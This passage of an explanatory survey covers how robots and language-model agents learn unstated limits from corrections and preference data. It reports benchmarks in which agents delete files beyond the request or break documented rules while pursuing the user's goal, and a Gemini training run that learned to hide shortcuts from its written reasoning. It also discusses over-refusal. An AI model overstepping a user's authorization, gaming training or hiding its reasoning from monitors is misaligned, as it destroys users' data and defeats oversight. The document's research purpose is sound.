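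In another test, the robot started with no norms and had to collect or throw away all the blocks it was allowed to. A simulated teacher corrected each mistake by giving the true permissions for that block, and its owner if an ownership norm applied. The robot made an average of 6.3 mistakes in each task. Without learning, it would have made 8.75 when collecting blocks and 15 when throwing them away.

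The teacher also corrected the robot when it wrongly left a block alone, an error that, like a needless detour, might otherwise go unnoticed.

### Mistaken corrections

An objector may be wrong about the rule. In the cafeteria example, the objection was good evidence because people rarely objected without a rule. If they objected to 25 percent of abandoned trays when no rule existed, instead of 5 percent, the violation and objection together would lower the probability of a rule from 0.5 to 0.40. Objections are therefore poor evidence of norms in a community where people habitually complain. The same is probably true of objections from three-year-olds, who readily protest when someone finds a new use for a broken snail shell.

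If a learner permanently eliminates every candidate constraint that conflicts with a correction, a single mistaken correction can eliminate the right one. In Xie and colleagues' method, a wrong nudge might do this, and the program could then report that its features were inadequate when the user had made a mistake. Their proof requires every correction to be consistent with some constraint that would satisfy the user, but the user's wishes may vary from moment to moment.

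Chou and colleagues' program can give a doubtful report of a violation less influence than a reliable one. It assigns each cell a probability of being forbidden. If a path is unsafe with probability 0.7, the probabilities of the cells along it must add up to at least 0.7. If the violation is certain, they must add up to at least 1.

Sometimes the correction is right but the learner is mistaken about something else. The ownership robot may believe that nobody owns a cup and then be told that it mustn't throw the cup away. Either the cup has an owner or there is another rule that the robot doesn't know about. Tan and colleagues use a heuristic to decide between these: if the robot's current rules conflict with more than 10 percent of the permissions people have given it, it looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps its rules and concludes that the cup probably belongs to someone.

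### Conflicting corrections

People may also disagree about what is safe. One person might stop a drone that comes within a meter of a table, while another stops it at three meters. Feldman and colleagues suggest learning a separate suspicious region from each person's stops and checking whether it contains about the expected share of the other person's stops. If both regions pass, the program can pool the data. If not, it can use the region that belongs to the person nearby, or avoid both regions to satisfy everyone.

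Avoiding both makes the drone at least as cautious as its most nervous user. Even a single user's stops may mark more than the forbidden set, because people often intervene when a crash seems imminent. The learned region then includes the user's safety margin, just as the obstacles inferred from the model-car drivers' paths included theirs.

Conflicting corrections may reflect different rules in different places, as conflicting views on marriage between cousins can, so it helps to remember who gave each correction and where.

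### Missing corrections

In the cafeteria example, silence after the violation lowered the probability of a rule from 0.25 to 0.15, assuming an onlooker had seen the abandoned tray. If the chance that anyone saw it were one in five, silence would lower the probability only to 0.23.

An onlooker may also notice a violation but say nothing, out of shyness or for another reason. Schmidt and Rakoczy describe experiments in which young children criticized members of their own group more than outsiders for breaking the arbitrary rules of a game. Outsiders, who have the most to learn, may therefore get the fewest corrections. In other experiments, children didn't protest at a harmful act if the person had no choice. They were excusing the person, so their silence didn't mean that the act was allowed.

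The ownership robot doesn't account for these possibilities. If nobody corrects it, it treats its prediction as correct and stores it as a new example. This worked in the simulation because the teacher noticed every mistake. In a real office, the robot might throw away papers while their owners were at lunch and count each lack of correction as evidence that papers are unowned or that throwing them away is allowed.

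Careful supervision can prevent corrections too. A stair gate makes a toddler safer, but she doesn't hear "No" when she heads for the stairs. She may not learn that the stairs are off limits until she visits a house without a gate.

Finally, a learner can't receive a correction for a kind of mistake it had no chance to make. Feldman and colleagues tested this by changing where the simulated drone started, which determined which obstacles it was likely to hit. They allowed the warning system to miss 5 percent of failures. When a quarter of the training flights started in the upper half of the room, the miss rate stayed near 5 percent however often later flights started there. When all the training flights started in the lower half, the miss rate rose with the share of later flights that started in the upper half.

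## Unstated limits in language models and agents

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Developers then train it on good answers to many kinds of request, and usually also on comparisons between better and worse answers. The good answers are demonstrations, and they show only what the model should do. For example, the assistant may never delete the owner's tax records in a thousand helpful replies about tidying a folder, but nothing in those replies marks deleting them as wrong.

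### Training on good answers and on rejected ones

Developers call training on good answers supervised fine-tuning. For a prompt x and a good answer y, it adjusts the model to reduce

−log P(y | x)

where P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the answer. A model writes in small pieces called tokens, so this probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. All possible answers have probabilities that add up to 1, so making the good answer more likely must make something else less likely. The objective doesn't determine what.

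Suppose a user asks an agent to clear temporary files out of a folder, and the agent has three possible responses. The table shows two possible results of fine-tuning on the first response.

| Response | Before training | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete only the temporary files | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Delete everything | 30% | 28% | 3% |
| Explain how to delete the files | 20% | 2% | 27% |

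The fine-tuning loss is 0.36 in both outcomes, even though the agent in outcome A still empties the folder more than a quarter of the time.

Preference training adds a rejected answer. In one common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), the developer supplies a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to the same prompt and reduces

−log σ(β × (Δ(y⁺) − Δ(y⁻)))

Here Δ is the change in an answer's log probability since this stage of training began, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The result gets smaller as Δ for the preferred answer rises relative to Δ for the rejected one. If "delete everything" is the rejected response and β is 1, the result is 0.51 for outcome A and 0.07 for outcome B, so training now favors B. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate model to predict people's preferences and then trains the language model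 to produce answers that the separate model scores highly.

A rejected answer has only lost a comparison, so it isn't necessarily forbidden. Someone who prefers the shorter of two correct explanations produces the same kind of data as someone who objects to losing their tax records. Like any correction, the comparison also has to isolate the fault. *SafeBranch* (2026), which concerns robots and other embodied agents, argues that an agent doesn't learn the safe choice at the critical step if the safe and unsafe examples come from separate runs that don't share a situation.

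### How much wrong answers add

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, measured the contribution of wrong answers separately from that of right ones. They took a pretrained model and trained two small add-ons for it, one on questions with correct answers and the other on questions with incorrect answers. To answer a multiple-choice question, the combined system scores each option by

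log P(option | question, first add-on) − log P(option | question, second add-on)

and picks the highest. An option loses points if it resembles the wrong answers that the second add-on has learned to produce. The table gives the accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text.

| Model and test | Before training | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
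|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ARC-Challenge | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral 7B, HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ARC-Challenge | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

On ARC-Challenge, increasing the number of incorrect answers from 64 to 128 raised Mistral's accuracy by nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. Training on correct answers made them more likely and irrelevant text less likely, but hardly reduced the probability of plausible wrong answers.

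Training on plausible wrong answers also helped the most. When Hamdan and Yuret used random answers from a different test, accuracy reached about 70 percent, which was still better than training on correct answers alone. They conclude that the model already had much of the scientific knowledge and that the wrong answers helped it use that knowledge, because a few hundred wrong answers can't contain much of the information needed for other questions. But the second add-on may also have learned how test writers make up wrong options, which could explain some of the further gain from plausible answers, though not the result with answers from another test.

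The experiment used small models and multiple-choice questions, and the combined system can't write its own answers. The experiment's finding about near misses still seems relevant to limits on behavior. For example, deleting a whole folder is a near miss for tidying it, and training on good examples alone may leave the deletion nearly as likely as it was before training.

Agents that operate a computer show a similar gap. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) trained an agent only on demonstrations of completed tasks. The agent succeeded at 49.0 percent of ordinary tasks but avoided only 6.7 percent of the attacks in a safety test. Adding demonstrations of how to finish a task safely when a risk comes up raised these figures to 53.2 and 13.0 percent. The paper attributes the remaining weakness to a lack of examples that show when to stop. Demonstrations of refusals can supply such examples. They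 contain only good behavior, but they aren't one-sided evidence in the strict sense, because each refusal marks a request as one the agent shouldn't carry out.

### Tests of limits that nobody stated

A user who asks an agent to delete an old draft expects it to leave the final proposal alone. *HINTBench* (2026) lists deleting the proposal as an example of an agent going beyond what the user authorized, along with canceling tomorrow's hotel booking when the user only wanted to cancel tonight's dinner reservation.

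*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 500 harmless programming tasks that an agent can finish without exceeding the user's request. In one, the user asks the agent to clean up a folder of five files. Two are trash, two belong to the project, and the fifth, .env.old, is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest. Three of the four agents in the paper's illustration deleted the passwords.

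Each task has "traps", which are automated checks on the files and the record of the agent's actions. A run counts as overeager if it triggers at least one. Qu and colleagues ran three scripted behaviors, from cautious to reckless, on each candidate task and kept the task only if the reckless one triggered traps that the cautious one avoided. They tested four agent programs, which give a language model its tools and permissions, with up to six models each, for about 7,500 runs in total. The table shows the share of overeager runs for the three models they tried in all four programs.

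| Agent program | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had the lowest rates of overeager behavior, while the other three ran with permissive settings. It also completed slightly more of the tasks than the others, so its low rates don't come from doing less. All the rates may be somewhat too high, because people who checked a sample of 50 runs agreed with about three quarters of the program's overeager verdicts. All the disagreements concerned one type of task.

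In a follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), much the same group (Qu, Liu and colleagues) ran four programs with five models each and found overeager behavior in 19.5 percent of 10,000 runs. Rates ranged from 4.8 percent for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2 percent for OpenHands with GLM-5. The test steers each agent toward the kinds of task on which it has already been overeager, adds small pressures to the prompts and files, and counts any unrequested creation or deletion of a file. Its rates therefore show how easily a search can find such behavior, and ordinary users should see it less often. The choice of program accounted for 56 percent of the variation between program-model pairs and the choice of model for 21 percent, but the safest program was not the same as in the earlier test.

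How often agents delete files without being asked depends heavily on the task. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents asked to write code deleted other files at most 0.5 percent of the time. When the task was to delete, add or move files, two of the agent programs, smolagents and OpenHands, deleted something they shouldn't have in 8 to 24 percent of runs, depending on the model. A developer who had watched only the coding tasks would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

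*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested agents on a wider range of unstated requirements in 205 simulated phone situations. For example, a user who asks an assistant to delete old documents to free up space presumably wants to keep active projects and anything without a backup. Another language model simulates the phone by following a written script, and the agent passes only if it meets every requirement on a list that it can't see. The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3 percent of the situations. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 38.5 percent, and the best open-weight model 27.3 percent.

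These scores understate how well the models would do on everyday requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a situation only if at least one leading model had failed it and at least one had passed. The agents also couldn't ask the user anything. Many of the requirements are extra services, such as turning on mono sound for two people sharing a pair of earphones, so an agent can fail one without violating a limit. On the 56 situations involving irreversible harm, the best score was 50 percent. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

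### Inference or a learned rule

An agent that doesn't delete .env.old may have opened the file, seen that it holds the only copy of some passwords and concluded that the user would want to keep it. Another agent may have learned in training never to delete files whose names begin with ".env". Both pass the test. To tell them apart, a tester could add a note that the passwords are now stored elsewhere and this copy should be deleted. The first agent would then delete the file, and the second would still leave it alone.

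Most published tests don't include such a contrast, so they can't show what share of good behavior comes from inference. They do show that agents rely heavily on explicit wording when they get it. Qu and colleagues wrote 76 tasks in two versions, identical except that only one stated what the user had authorized, and gave both to Claude Code. Removing the statement raised the overeager rate from 0.0 to 17.1 percent with GLM-4.6, from 3.9 to 21.1 percent with MiniMax-M2.7 and from 3.9 to 15.8 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the difference for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 points in the larger set of tasks, where the researchers also varied several other features.

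Even without the statement, the agents stayed within bounds in about four fifths of those tasks. Some of this may be inference and some may be habits from training, and in some tasks the agent may simply have had no reason to touch the wrong file. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's analysis of failures suggests that agents often don't start to infer the limits. In 156 partly successful runs where the agent could have found the information it needed, a common fault was acting without looking for it. A learned rule can't replace looking when the limit depends on the circumstances, such as whether a backup exists.

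### Limits in a document

Organizations usually write their rules down, but the person who assigns a task rarely repeats them. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle such rules in 97 office tasks that nobody can complete without breaking one. In one example, a finance procedure requires two signatures on each payment, and the payment tool shows that one is missing. The only acceptable response is to do part of the job, stop and report.

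Lee and colleagues tested agents based on 12 open-weight models on different versions of the same tasks. The agents broke a rule in 4.7 percent of runs when the user stated it and in 32.2 percent when it appeared only in a document that the task pointed to. These rates rose to 8.5 and 43.6 percent when the researchers told the agents to finish the job and sent them up to six automatic reminders if they stopped early.

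With the added pressure, 98.3 percent of these agents' violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning. The agent most often gave the user's goal as its reason for going ahead.

All 12 models used the same agent program and saw the same documents, but without the added pressure, six broke document rules in 50 to 66 percent of runs and the other six in 0.5 to 6.2 percent. Training therefore seems to determine whether a model treats a rule in a document as binding. The conclusion that the agent program matters more than the model may hold only for models that are fairly similar in how they treat such rules.

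*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents kept most of the benefit of safety training after further training for helpfulness. Earlier studies had usually found that further training weakened that benefit.

People can read, check and change a written limit, but no document covers every case. The cleanup task would need a rule about old password files, which few people would think to write. An inferred limit can cover a case that nobody foresaw, but the user finds out what the agent has inferred only when it acts. Do and colleagues argue that written guidance isn't enough for coding agents because the agents' problem is poor control over their actions rather than a lack of knowledge. The researchers' combination of guidelines and purpose-built tools reduced misbehavior by 52 percent in smolagents and 32 percent in OpenHands.

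### Refusing harmless requests

A model that learns to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Researchers call this form of overgeneralization over-refusal.

Leading models now make few such mistakes on the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models 5,914 harmless, 1,149 controversial and 601 harmful prompts, pooled from ten public collections. The paper describes the classic over-refusal tests as close to saturated, with little room left for improvement. But the models still refused some harmless and controversial prompts. The researchers tried each of these refused prompts four more times, 18,072 attempts in all, which implies that the models had refused about 11 percent of the harmless and controversial prompts the first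 time.

A model that never refuses anything has the lowest possible refusal rate, so a low rate doesn't show that a model refuses the right requests. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 models on 141 prompts about biological research, therefore added 15 prompts that a model should refuse at least 95 percent of the time. It also counts empty and filtered responses as refusals, so a rate can reflect the company's filter as well as the model's own behavior.

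*Beyond Task Completion* found that demonstrations of a safe way to continue preserve more of an agent's usefulness than additional examples of refusals do. For example, an agent that encounters a suspicious pop-up while booking a train can close the pop-up and finish the booking.

### A penalty on the wrong behavior

Training can also punish something other than the act it was meant to discourage. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave an example from Google in October 2026. Google had a penalty for shortcuts, which are ways of earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended. In one training run, it accidentally applied this penalty to the reasoning that the model wrote out before answering. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without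 mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent over the same period. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same percentage, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80.

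The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The passage doesn't establish that the penalty also caused the increase in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway.

The penalty taught the model to avoid mentioning a shortcut rather than to avoid taking one. A child whose parents scold her only when she admits to taking a cookie could learn the same lesson. This error is particularly harmful because written reasoning is one of the main places developers look for violations, so the penalty also made later violations harder to correct. Google cites the run as a reason for its policy of not penalizing what models write in their reasoning.

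### The case for teaching norms

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2019 that developers should try to teach AI systems norms, with an emphasis on what not to do. Many researchers had hoped to have machines learn human values in full, so that a machine could pursue them without supervision. Shah thinks this is very hard, partly because people can't say exactly what their values are, and that it may not be necessary. His argument runs roughly as follows:

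1. People can keep building better AI systems as long as no system makes a mistake so bad that it ends the process.
2. Ordinary AI research will go on improving what systems can do.
3. Catastrophe comes from a system that doesn't know what it must not do, so that is where more work is needed.
4. People learn the norms of their society fairly well, which shows that the problem can be solved.

He adds that researchers can judge progress on norms now because they already know many of the norms a system should follow. Human contracts also depend on norms. For example, everyone expects a cleaner to know not to break the vases without being told. A machine might even learn this without watching anyone, because if a vase in a busy room is still intact, people have probably been taking care not to knock it over.

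Shah warns that a sufficiently intelligent system pursuing a goal will probably find the nearest plan that no norm rules out. He considers this very likely if the norms are fixed, but thinks it might not happen if they change as fast as the world does. A related worry is that norms are suited to human abilities. People are generally allowed to say whatever others find interesting, which does little harm because nobody is overwhelmingly interesting. A far more capable system could follow the same norm and produce text that people can't stop reading.

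Norms also conflict and have exceptions. A robot that never enters a home without an invitation would leave someone inside a burning apartment. Doing nothing can also violate a norm, as when a robot blocks a doorway by standing still or fails to help an injured person. Norms differ between groups and change over time, so the system has to work out whose norms apply. Shah accepts that written laws are a good starting point, but he expects systems to need inference too, because following laws literally gives bad results in unusual cases. He also acknowledges that it isn't clear how to frame norm-following as the kind of optimization problem that AI methods usually solve.

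Lee and colleagues' results raise a difficulty for the third step. Most of the agents that broke a rule in their sample had just written it down, so they had already recognized it. Teaching them to recognize norms would not have stopped them unless it also made them put the norms ahead of finishing the job.
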